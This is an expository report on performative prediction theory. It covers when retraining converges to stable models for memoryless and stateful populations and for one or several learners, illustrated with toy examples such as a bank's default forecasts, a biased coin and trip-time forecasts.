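# Performative prediction with and without memory, for one learner and for several

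## What performative prediction is, and where memory and several learners enter

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that past and future examples come from one fixed distribution that the model's outputs cannot alter. A traffic forecast breaks that assumption when drivers read it and switch roads. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the subject and gave it a formal framework in *Performative Prediction*. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one.

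In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely read economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecast can still come true after publication, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), whose survey is also titled *Performative Prediction*, present the theory of performative prediction as a counterpart to that reply for models that predict from data about individuals. The question is whether a learner that keeps refitting its model to fresh data will ever reach such a self-consistent prediction.

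### A bank and its applicants

The standard case is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. The bank is the learner, the applicants are the population, and the numbers that define the bank's model are its parameters, θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on one example z, which is an applicant's features and whether the applicant defaulted.

Perdomo and colleagues describe two ways the bank's model changes its own data. A high predicted risk leads the bank to charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants also adapt, for instance by changing how many credit lines they hold open to look safer. The theory represents both effects with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of examples that results when the bank deploys model θ, without modeling either mechanism in detail. The bank does not know this map and sees only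 the data it produces.

As a toy example, suppose the bank predicts the same default rate θ for every applicant and bases its interest rate on θ. When θ = 0, the bank charges its lowest interest rate and 4% of borrowers default. Each percentage point added to θ makes loans more expensive and raises the actual default rate by half a percentage point. The share of defaulters under D(θ) is therefore 0.04 + 0.5θ. The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so the best-fitting prediction is the default rate in the data.

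A bank that starts by predicting 4% sees 6% of its borrowers default. It refits, predicts 6% and sees 7%; it predicts 7% and sees 7.5%. This is retraining, which the papers call repeated risk minimization: the learner replaces its model by the one with the lowest average loss on the latest data, again and again. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

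The predictions converge to 8%, and a prediction of 8% leads to a default rate of exactly 8%. Such a model is called performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data that results from using it, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is its loss on the data it would itself bring about. A stable model may not be optimal. In the toy bank, the performative risk is 0.04 + 0.42θ, which is about 0.074 at the stable prediction of 8% and 0.04 at a prediction of zero. Predicting zero lowers the risk because the bank then offers its cheapest credit, which makes defaults rare and therefore easier to predict. But 4% of borrowers still default, so the optimal prediction is wrong and retraining would immediately change it.

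Perdomo and colleagues make the same point with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the coin's natural bias is μ and the forecast adds to it with strength ε, the stable model has parameter μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, these parameters are 0.25 and about 0.33. The optimal forecast exaggerates the bias because doing so makes the outcome less uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low loss: learning, which fits current conditions, and steering, which changes them. Retraining is designed only for learning, and any steering it causes is incidental.

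Stability is also far easier to verify than optimality. The bank collects data under its current model, refits, and checks whether the model changed. Verifying optimality would require knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data the learner sees gives it no reason to change its model, even though a better one may exist.

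### Distance, smoothness, curvature and contraction

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the data and the model respond to each other. Three constants measure this, and this report uses the same letters for them throughout.

Measuring how strongly the data react to the model requires a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance because it is how far, on average, earth must be carried to turn a heap shaped like one distribution into a heap shaped like the other. If 4 borrowers in 100 default under one model and 6 in 100 under another, two outcomes in every hundred must change from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.02. The sensitivity ε is the most the distribution can move, in this distance, per unit of change in the model. In the toy bank, raising the prediction from 0 to 0.04 moves the data by 0.02, so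 ε is 0.5. The same definition covers applicants who adapt to the model. In the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, each applicant shifts the adjustable features from x to x − εθ, so a change of one unit in a coefficient moves every applicant by ε.

The smoothness constant β bounds how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data changes. The slope of (y − θ)² with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 when θ or y changes by 1, so β = 2.

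The strong convexity constant, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. A loss is γ-strongly convex if its graph rises above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The squared error rises by exactly the squared distance, so it has γ = 2, while a straight line has γ = 0. Curvature matters because the minimum of a sharply curved loss moves little when the data shift, while the minimum of a shallow one can move far. For example, the loss γθ²/2 − βyθ has its minimum at θ = βy/γ, so a shift of one unit in y moves the best model by β/γ units.

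A one-unit change in the model moves the data by at most ε, which shifts the next best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ. This bound is the feedback strength ρ. For the toy bank, ρ = 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5.

A contraction is a rule that multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most some fixed factor below 1. The toy bank's retraining rule, in percentage points, is "halve the prediction and add 4". Applied repeatedly to 0 and 16, it gives 4 and 12, then 6 and 10, then 7 and 9. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, here 8, and applying the rule repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. For one learner and a population without memory, retraining is a contraction whenever ρ is below 1.

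### Whether the population remembers

The distribution map assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, as Perdomo and colleagues note in their comparison with causal inference. This strong assumption means that the population reacts only to the current model, regardless of which models came before it. Such a population is stateless, or memoryless.

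Loan applicants may not respond to the deployed model alone. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) points out that what applicants do next also depends on their current financial position, and that news of a changed credit model reaches some groups later than others. The paper replaces the distribution map with a transition map Tr(d; θ), which takes the current distribution d and the deployed model θ and returns the next distribution. Since d depends on earlier models, the next distribution does too. A population that behaves this way is called stateful, or said to have memory.

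In one of their examples the new distribution is a blend of the old one and the response to the current model. Suppose the blend is half and half for the toy bank, which starts with a default rate of 4% and keeps predicting 4%. The default rate would jump to 6% and stay there without memory, but with memory it rises to 5%, then 5.5%, then 5.75%, even though the bank has changed nothing. The limit of 6% is the settled distribution for that model (the papers say "fixed point distribution"), which a population with memory reaches if a single model stays deployed. Not every transition map has one, since under some maps a constant model makes the population alternate between two distributions forever. Where a settled distribution exists, the earlier definitions still apply. A stable model is best on its own settled distribution, and an optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged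 on the distribution that would settle around it.

How much memory a population has depends partly on how often the learner retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that the basic framework doesn't specify how long people take to react, but assumes they have finished before the learner deploys the next model. Drivers may settle into a new pattern within hours of a change in route recommendations, whereas borrowers may need years to work out a new credit model. A bank could therefore treat its applicants as memoryless if it retrained once a decade, but not if it retrained every month.

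### Whether there is one learner or several

Applicants usually face more than one bank. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the framework to n learners, each with its own model and loss. Learner i sees data from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ), which depends on every learner's model. Sometimes the learners all see the same data, as when several navigation apps forecast travel times on roads where their combined advice has affected traffic. In other cases they see different data, as when each university receives its own applications from students who have tailored them to several universities.

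With several learners, the counterpart of stability is a stable equilibrium (or "performatively stable equilibrium"), in which each learner's model is best on the data that all the models together produce, treating those data as fixed. The counterpart of optimality is a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could lower its loss by changing its own model, even after counting the effect of the change on the data. Navigation apps are in a stable equilibrium when no app can improve its fit to the traffic it observes. They are in a Nash equilibrium only if no app could do better by issuing a different forecast and so changing the traffic.

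The two questions, about memory and about the number of learners, are independent, and together they give four settings.

| | Population without memory | Population with memory |
|---|---|---|
| **One learner** | A daily traffic forecast, by which commuters choose between car and train each morning | A college's admission criteria, which reach different high schools at different speeds |
| **Several learners** | Competing navigation apps, whose combined advice determines today's traffic | Streaming services whose users gradually move their listening to whichever serves them better |

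The examples in the top row come from Brown, Hod and Kalemaj's (2021) slides for *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*. For the bottom right, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, study users who divide their time among services and adjust that division step by step. The current division is the population's memory, because next month's audience for each service depends on how users divide their time this month.

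The same activity can fall into different cells, depending on how it is modeled. The slides use college admissions to illustrate memory, with one institution and news that spreads slowly. Narang and colleagues use them to illustrate competition, with many universities and applicants who respond at once. Each description leaves out part of how real admissions work, and a theorem proved for one need not hold for the other.

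The word "player" has two meanings in this literature. When Perdomo and colleagues call strategic classification a "two-player game", the players are an institution and the people it classifies. The institution moves first and the people respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game, and a performatively optimal model is the institution's best first move. Narang and colleagues count only the learners as players and represent the population's response with the maps Dᵢ. A "two-player game" in the first sense therefore has only one learner, while two rival banks facing the same applicants are a multiplayer problem in the second sense.

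The number of learners and whether the population has memory are separate properties, although "two-player" is commonly paired with "stateless" and "many-player" with "stateful". Brown and colleagues study a single learner whose population has memory. Narang and colleagues study several learners whose population has none, and Dean and colleagues describe that line of multiplayer work as treating the population as "homogeneous and stateless". Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, treat several learners and dependence on past models as separate extensions of the basic setting. Their example of dependence on past models is a music platform whose listeners' tastes reflect all past recommendations, which does not require a competitor. The common pairing is partly understandable, since rivals that retrain can make one learner's data depend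 on its own past models even when the population has no memory.

### Two senses of path dependence

"Path dependence" has two meanings in this subject. It can mean that the data depend on past models, which is memory as defined above. It can also mean that where retraining ends depends on where it starts, because there are several stable models and retraining may reach any of them.

Memory and dependence on the starting prediction can each occur without the other. Suppose borrowers have no memory, and a bank charges a standard rate when predicted risk is below 5% and a penalty rate otherwise. At the standard rate 2% of borrowers default, and at the penalty rate 10% do. A bank that starts by predicting 3% sees 2% default, predicts 2%, and stays there. One that starts at 6% sees 10% default and stays at 10%. Both predictions are stable, and which one the bank reaches depends only on where it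 starts. In the half-and-half bank's case, by contrast, the data always depend partly on earlier models, yet if the bank retrains every round it ends at 8% from any start. A contraction has only one fixed point, so the final prediction can't depend on the start, but memory can still affect the predictions along the way.

*Which Echo Chamber?* (Dong and Ratliff, 2021) examines which starting models lead to which outcome. The region of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting models that lead to it. If the performative risk is a landscape with several valleys, a learner that followed the full slope downhill would reach the floor of the valley it began in. A learner that retrains by small steps follows only part of the slope, because it ignores how its own changes shift the data. Dong and Ratliff treat the ignored part as a disturbance and prove that if it is small enough, and the learner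 starts close enough to a valley floor, the learner still approaches that floor and stays near it. The required closeness is a sufficient condition, so the true region of attraction may be larger than the one their proof covers.

Their illustration is a company that hires from two equally productive groups, using a noisy measure of productivity and, at first, group membership. If one group makes up less than 30% of those hired, fewer of its members apply in the next round. If it makes up more, its applications grow until it is half the pool. The simulations begin with the group at 30% of applicants and differ in the weights of the first hiring model. After 300 rounds, the model ignores group membership whether or not its first weights favoured the group. The group is still applying if those weights favoured it, but its applications have dwindled if they did not. A hiring rule that ignores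 group membership can therefore still receive few applications from a group because an earlier, unfair rule discouraged its members from applying.

The example does not isolate the effect of the starting point, because the applicant pool also has memory. Next round's applicants depend on how many of the group applied and were hired in this one, as Dong and Ratliff acknowledge in a footnote. They fit this into the stateless framework by treating the group's share of applicants as part of the learner's decision, so the two outcomes count as separate equilibria even though the hiring rules are nearly identical. This is mathematically valid, but the company does not choose that share the way it chooses its hiring weights. In the simulation, the first hiring model therefore has a lasting effect through the applicant pool's memory, whereas the bank with the 5% cutoff shows dependence on the starting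 point without memory.

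## 2020: One learner and a population without memory

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining is sure to converge. For a loss with smoothness β and strong convexity γ, and a distribution map with sensitivity ε, the condition is that the feedback strength ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Exactly one stable model θ* then exists, and after k rounds of retraining from any starting model θ₀,

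‖θₖ − θ*‖ ≤ ρᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of parameters. Optimization researchers call this a linear rate: every round multiplies the remaining distance by ρ or less. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. With ρ = 0.9, the same improvement can take 66 rounds.

### Why retraining contracts

The tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the proof in two steps. The data move at most ε times as far as the deployed model, and the best-fitting model moves at most β/γ times as far as the data.

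For the step from data to model, compare two deployed models, θ and φ. Let a be the best model for the data D(θ) and b the best model for D(φ). Write g(x) for the average slope of the loss at model x over D(θ), and h(x) for the average slope over D(φ). Because a and b are minima, g(a) = 0 and h(b) = 0. (If a minimum lies at the edge of the allowed range, these become inequalities and the argument still works.)

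Strong convexity makes the slope grow at a rate of at least γ as a model moves away from its minimum, so

(b − a) · g(b) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

Since h(b) is zero, g(b) equals g(b) − h(b), which is the slope at a single model averaged over two different datasets. A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein limits such differences. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein-1 distance W between them. Here that gives

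(b − a) · g(b) ≤ β‖b − a‖W.

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ leaves ‖b − a‖ ≤ (β/γ)W.

The step from model to data follows from the definition of sensitivity, which bounds W by ε‖θ − φ‖. So ‖b − a‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖. When ρ is below 1, retraining is therefore a contraction, and by Banach's theorem there is a unique stable model. The proof uses the absence of memory in the step from model to data, where the distance between the two datasets depends only on the two models. If the population remembered earlier models, the two datasets could differ even with θ = φ.

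### What goes wrong when ρ is 1 or more

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the threshold is tight: for problems with ρ of 1 or more, the same assumptions no longer ensure convergence. A one-parameter example from Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, makes the reason visible. The data consist of a single number, z = 1 + εθ, and the loss is γθ²/2 − βzθ. The best model for z is βz/γ, so retraining replaces θ by β/γ + ρθ. Take β = γ and start from zero:

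- With ρ = 0.5, the models are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.
- With ρ = 1, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists.
- With ρ = 2, they are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A stable model exists at −1, but retraining from anywhere else moves away from it.

Taking small steps down the slope instead of refitting completely doesn't help here, because every step still points away from the stable model.

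Retraining can also fail by overshooting. The running example in the same paper is a forecast of trip times, where predicting a slow trip keeps drivers off the route and makes the trip faster. Suppose the usual time is 30 minutes and each extra minute in the forecast shortens the trip by 1.5 minutes, which makes ρ = 1.5 under squared error. If an app forecasts 32 minutes, the trip takes 27. The app then forecasts 27 and the trip takes 34.5, so it forecasts 34.5 and the trip takes 23.25. Smaller updates do work in this case. If the app moves its forecast only a tenth of the way toward each observed time, the forecast goes from 32 to 31.5 to about 31.1 and settles at 30. The threshold is therefore a worst-case limit, and whether retraining fails beyond it in a particular problem depends on the direction of the feedback and on the updating rule.

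Alternatively, the learner can train on datasets from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach converges for a broader class of problems. The learner then has a memory, but the population still responds only to the current model.

The theorem requires strong convexity as well as weak feedback. For example, let the loss be βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ restricted to the range from −1 to 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is smallest at θ = −1. That choice makes y negative, and the loss is then smallest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, and never reaches the stable model at 0. This matters in practice because the losses of neural networks are not strongly convex in their parameters.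 *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by measuring how the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

Above the threshold, the learner may not reach a stable model, and there may be more than one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the set of allowed models is closed and bounded. Work from January 2026 showed that finding one can still be computationally intractable. An abrupt response, such as a penalty interest rate that starts at a predicted risk of 5%, has no finite ε. Research later in 2026 handled such jumps by randomising over models.

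### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated credit market. They used a public Kaggle dataset of borrowers' financial histories and defaults, balanced between defaulters and non-defaulters. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a version with 18,357 people and ten features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 each. In the simulation, a bank fits a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. A penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex.

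Applicants can alter three of the ten features. Each applicant weighs a lower predicted risk against a penalty that grows with the square of the alteration. A larger ε reduces the penalty, so the best shift, −εθ, is larger. The alterations do not change whether an applicant defaults. The simulation therefore models gaming by applicants but not the effect of interest rates on default.

The bank sees the whole dataset in every round, so there is no sampling noise. WhyNot, the software library that includes the simulator, makes the population memoryless by resetting applicants to their original features before they respond to each new model. WhyNot's code also has a "memory" switch that lets applicants start from the features they had already altered.

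The experiments used ε values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per round, followed the same pattern more slowly. In a separate run of 30 rounds with ε = 80, the loss stayed near 0.615 and accuracy near 70%, so applicants' reactions changed the model's performance only slightly.

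Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated β = 4.72 and γ = 0.054 for this problem, so the threshold for ε is about 0.011. Of the four values tested, only 0.01 is below it, with ρ ≈ 0.87. Retraining still converged at ε = 100, where ρ is about 8,700. They ran it there because they needed the stable model as a reference point for other experiments.

The theorem is so conservative here partly because its constants describe worst cases. The value 0.054 is the strength of the penalty on large weights and leaves out any curvature that the data add. The value of β allows for changes in all ten features, although applicants can alter only three. A bank that calculated ρ for this problem would learn that small ε is safe, but little about how large ε can be before retraining fails.

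### How far a stable model can be from an optimal one

Convergence would be of limited use if the stable model predicted badly. The biased coin gives an exact measure of the shortfall. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. The forecast is 1/2 + θX and the loss is squared error. Writing q = μ + εθ for the true bias, the average loss is

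(1/4 − q²) + (q − θ)².

The term 1/4 − q² measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (q − θ)² how far the forecast is from the true probability. Retraining treats q as fixed, so it sets θ equal to q. The stable model therefore satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimal model, substitute μ + εθ for q before minimising. The loss becomes

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and for ε below 1/2 its minimum is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the two models compare as follows.

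| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast when X = +1 | 75% | 83.3% |
| True probability when X = +1 | 75% | 76.7% |
| Unpredictability of the outcome | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Error in the forecast | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Total loss | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points, but the outcome's unpredictability falls by 0.0086, about twice the cost of that error.

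Perdomo and colleagues proved a general limit on this gap. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, then every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. Let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. Moving the optimal model from that data to its own can lower its loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and hence d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

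For the coin, L = 1 and γ = 2, so the limit is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic set μ to zero, which makes the performative risk 1/4 + (1 − 2ε)θ². Retraining converges to θ = 0 for every ε below 1, but once ε exceeds 1/2, θ = 0 has the highest performative risk of any model. At ε = 0.6, the stable forecast is always 50% and its loss is 0.25. A forecaster who announces certainty, with θ = 0.5, makes the outcome match the forecast 80% of the time and lowers the loss to 0.20. The two models are 0.5 apart, within the limit of 0.6, but that limit is little help because θ can only range from −0.5 to 0.5.

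In other problems there is no gap. One example is the trip-time forecast with a usual time of 30 minutes, ten extra minutes in rain, and an ε of 0.25. The stable model forecasts 30 minutes in dry weather and 38 in rain. Both forecasts are exactly right, so no other model can do better, and the stable model is also optimal. The coin differs because its outcome remains random, and a forecaster can do better by reducing that randomness.

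### Learning from one example at a time

The convergence theorem assumes that the learner sees the entire distribution after each deployment, but a real bank sees only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ρ is below 1/2, retraining on samples comes within a chosen distance δ of the stable model with high probability. Their bound on the sample size grows as (1/εδ)ᵐ, where m is the number of values recorded for each example. With the ten credit features and the default outcome, m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the bound by 2,048.

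Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this dependence on m by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each example. They first extended the guarantee for gradient descent on the full distribution from ε below γ/(γ + β), the limit in the 2020 theory, to ε below γ/β, the same threshold as for retraining. However, the guaranteed progress per step is much smaller than for retraining. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a gradient step shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least 5%, while a full refit halves it.

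Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a geometric explanation, which they credit to Drusvyatskiy and Xiao. Ideally, the learner would follow the slope of the loss on the stable model's data, but it can only measure the slope on its current data. The two slopes differ by at most εβ times the distance to the stable model, while the ideal slope is at least γ times that distance. When ρ is below 1, the angle between them is therefore less than 90 degrees, and at ρ = 0.5 it is at most 30 degrees. Each step still makes some progress in the right direction, and the difference between the slopes disappears as the learner approaches the stable model. Kehrenberg and colleagues recount that Drusvyatskiy and Xiao extended the analysis to several other standard algorithms, including clipped and accelerated gradient methods.

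A learner that updates on one example at a time must also decide when to deploy. Under greedy deployment, it releases a new model after every example. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data collected under the model already in use, and only then releases the result.

For greedy deployment with suitably decreasing steps, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that after k updates the expected squared distance to the stable model is at most

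M / ((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²).

In this formula σ² and L² limit the size of the slopes measured on single examples, so L no longer means what it did before. M is the larger of 2σ² and 8L² times the initial squared distance. The error falls in proportion to 1/k, as it does for stochastic gradient descent on a fixed distribution. Feedback replaces the curvature γ with γ − εβ, which equals γ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 the effective curvature is a tenth of γ, and since the bound contains its square, the learner may need about a hundred times as many examples as it would without feedback.

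Lazy deployment approximates full retraining. The learner collects about n₀kᵅ examples after deployment k, so its batches grow, and α sets how fast. The initial error shrinks by a factor close to ρ² per deployment in squared distance, and the remaining sampling error falls roughly as 1/kᵅ. To bring the expected squared distance down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ examples and 1/δ deployments. Lazy deployment needs about (1/δ)^(1/α) deployments and, for large n₀, close to (1/δ)^((α+1)/α) examples. For δ = 1/10,000, with constant factors left out, the orders of magnitude are:

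| | Deployments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

The omitted constants matter most when α is large. Even the first batch has to be large, and lazy deployment needs at least as many rounds as exact retraining, which takes more than ten at this precision if ρ is 0.9.

Experiments in the same paper compared the two schedules on the simple task of estimating the mean of a normal distribution whose mean is 10 + εθ. The threshold for ε is 1 and the stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 at ε = 0.2 and 100 at ε = 0.9. Greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic add that the greedy learner deployed 50,000 models in this comparison and the lazy one 200. That difference could decide which schedule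 a company chooses, since each release takes engineering work and forces users to adapt.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same pattern in the credit simulator, this time with one applicant per update. Greedy deployment was preferable at ε = 0.001, well inside the guaranteed range. At ε = 100, lazy deployment was far better and improved further with larger α. The second comparison is weaker evidence about the theory, because no guarantee applies at that ε and they adjusted the step sizes by trial.

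Kehrenberg and colleagues note that when the loss is not convex, a learner cannot expect to reach an exactly stable model. It can aim for a model where the average slope of the loss, on the data it gives rise to, is close to zero. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic summarise results in which greedy deployment approaches such a model up to an error that depends on ε, and lazy deployment can reduce that error by using larger batches.

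Greedy deployment also relies most heavily on the assumption that the population has no memory. In the run with 50,000 deployments, the data adjust fully to each new model before the learner draws its next example. Lazy deployment assumes the same instant adjustment only 200 times. A bank using it could also wait after each release and discard the applications that arrived while people were still reacting.

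## 2020 to 2022: One learner and a population that remembers

Brown and colleagues examined whether retraining still converges when the population is adjusting to an earlier model, as when borrowers are still responding to last year's credit model. The 2020 convergence proof does not cover this case. In round t, the learner deploys θₜ, the population moves to dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ), and the learner observes dₜ and refits. The transition map Tr is fixed and deterministic, but the learner does not know it.

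"Performative Prediction in a Stateful World" gives three examples of memory. The half-and-half bank fits one of them, geometric decay, where the next distribution is (1 − δ)d + δD(θ). Here d is the current distribution and D(θ) is the one the population would settle into if model θ stayed in place. The share of the population that responds to the current model is δ, which is 0.5 for the bank, and an old model's influence is multiplied by 1 − δ every round.

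Whole groups can also respond late. With k equal groups, group 1 responds to the current model, group 2 to the previous one, and so on back to group k, which responds to the model from k − 1 rounds ago. If the learner keeps one model in place for k rounds, every group is responding to that model by the kth round.

The remaining example is a Markov chain, a process in which people move between states with probabilities that depend only on their current state. The deployed model sets those probabilities. Suppose that each month 10% of borrowers in good standing fall behind and 40% of those who are behind catch up. The share who are behind settles at 20%. If a new model raises interest rates, so that 20% fall behind and 30% catch up each month, the share who are behind rises to 30% after one month and 35% after two, and approaches 40%.

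### Stable pairs and long-run loss

Brown and colleagues call a stable model together with its settled distribution a stable pair. To ensure that the population does settle, they assume that the transition map satisfies

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W(d, d′) + ε ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the Wasserstein-1 distance. The constant ε now limits two effects: how much of a difference in the present data carries over to the next round, and how far a change of model moves the data at once. If ε is below 1 and the model stays fixed, the transition map is a contraction. By Banach's theorem, each model then has exactly one settled distribution, and the population approaches it from any start.

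The optimal model has the lowest long-run loss, which is the loss on the distribution the population settles into under that model. This criterion excludes the losses the learner incurs while the population is settling. It also compares only strategies that use a single model throughout. Brown and colleagues' slides left open whether cycling between a few states might be good enough.

### Why the threshold is stricter

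Their main theorem, Theorem 4, covers a learner that retrains every round without waiting for the population to settle. If

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

there is exactly one stable pair, and retraining converges to it at a linear rate. To see where the condition comes from, take two populations whose distributions are W apart. As in the memoryless proof, the best models for them differ by at most (β/γ)W. After the learner deploys those models, the new distributions differ by at most εW carried over from the old data, plus ε(β/γ)W due to the models. The total is ε(1 + β/γ)W, so the gap shrinks if that factor is below 1. The published proof applies the same argument to the data and the model together.

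When β = γ, this condition requires ε to be below 1/2, whereas the memoryless theorem allows anything below 1. Brown and colleagues show with their Example 4 that the difference is real. The population consists of a single outcome d, the learner forecasts it under squared error, and neither number can be less than 1. The next outcome is

1 + εd + εθ.

Refitting sets the forecast equal to the latest outcome, so each new outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. Starting from 1 with ε = 0.4, the outcomes are 1.8, 2.44, 2.95, and they approach 5. With ε = 0.6 they are 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, and they grow without limit.

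The outcome's immediate response to the forecast is the same size as in a memoryless problem with the same ε, but the effects accumulate. Suppose ε = 0.6 and the learner raises its forecast by one unit and keeps it there. The outcome rises by 0.6 in the first round. It rises by another 0.36 in the second, because 0.6 of the first rise carries over, then by 0.216 in the third, and so on. The total rise approaches 1.5, so the outcome eventually moves further than the forecast did.

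In general the total response is ε + ε² + ε³ + …, which equals ε/(1 − ε). The same bound holds for whole distributions. Let d₁ and d₂ be the settled distributions of models θ₁ and θ₂. Since each is unchanged by its own model, the assumption on the transition map gives

W(d₁, d₂) ≤ ε W(d₁, d₂) + ε ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

and therefore W(d₁, d₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The settled distribution thus has a sensitivity of at most ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε by this value in the 2020 condition εβ/γ < 1 gives ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which is exactly the condition in Theorem 4.

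At ε = 0.6, a stable forecast would have to equal 1/(1 − 2ε) = −5, which is outside the allowed range, so no stable pair exists. The optimal forecast is 1, the lowest allowed, even though the outcome then settles at 4. Raising the forecast would raise the outcome by more, which would widen the gap between them. At ε = 0.4, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 5.

With the same substitution, the 2020 bound on the distance between stable and optimal models becomes 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)). When the learner sees only samples, Brown and colleagues need a condition twice as strict, 2ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, and a sample size that again grows exponentially with the number of values recorded per person.

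A bank could not easily check these conditions. It chooses its own loss function, but as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, it has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists or to measure the map's sensitivity. There were no guarantees for data that depend arbitrarily on past models until Farina and Perdomo provided them in 2026.

### When memory helps

Theorem 4 uses one constant, ε, for both carry-over and response, so it does not cover some simple cases. The half-and-half bank carries over half of any difference in its data, so ε is at least 0.5 and ε(1 + β/γ) is at least 1. The theorem therefore does not apply to this bank, although retraining does bring it to 8%.

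*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects in reinforcement learning, where the learner deploys a rule for choosing actions instead of a predictive model. The argument above can separate them too. If c bounds the carry-over and r bounds the immediate response to the model, the gap between two populations shrinks whenever c + rβ/γ < 1. Under geometric decay, c = 1 − δ and r = δε, where ε is now the sensitivity of D(θ). The condition becomes 1 − δ + δρ < 1, which holds whenever ρ < 1. This kind of memory therefore slows convergence but doesn't change the 2020 threshold. The toy bank removes half of its error per round without memory and a quarter with δ = 0.5.

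Above the threshold, memory can even turn divergence into convergence. Let the outcome respond to a forecast θ as a + bθ, and let a share δ of the population update each round. If the last outcome was y, the learner forecasts y, and the next outcome is

(1 − δ)y + δ(a + by).

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − δ(1 − b). In the trip-time example b is −1.5, so without memory the factor is −1.5 and the forecasts swing farther from 30 minutes each round. If only half the drivers reconsider their route each day, the factor is −0.25, and a trip time of 32 minutes is followed by 29.5, 30.125 and 29.97. The drivers who keep to their old route offset most of the others' overreaction. Retraining converges in this example as long as δ is below 0.8.

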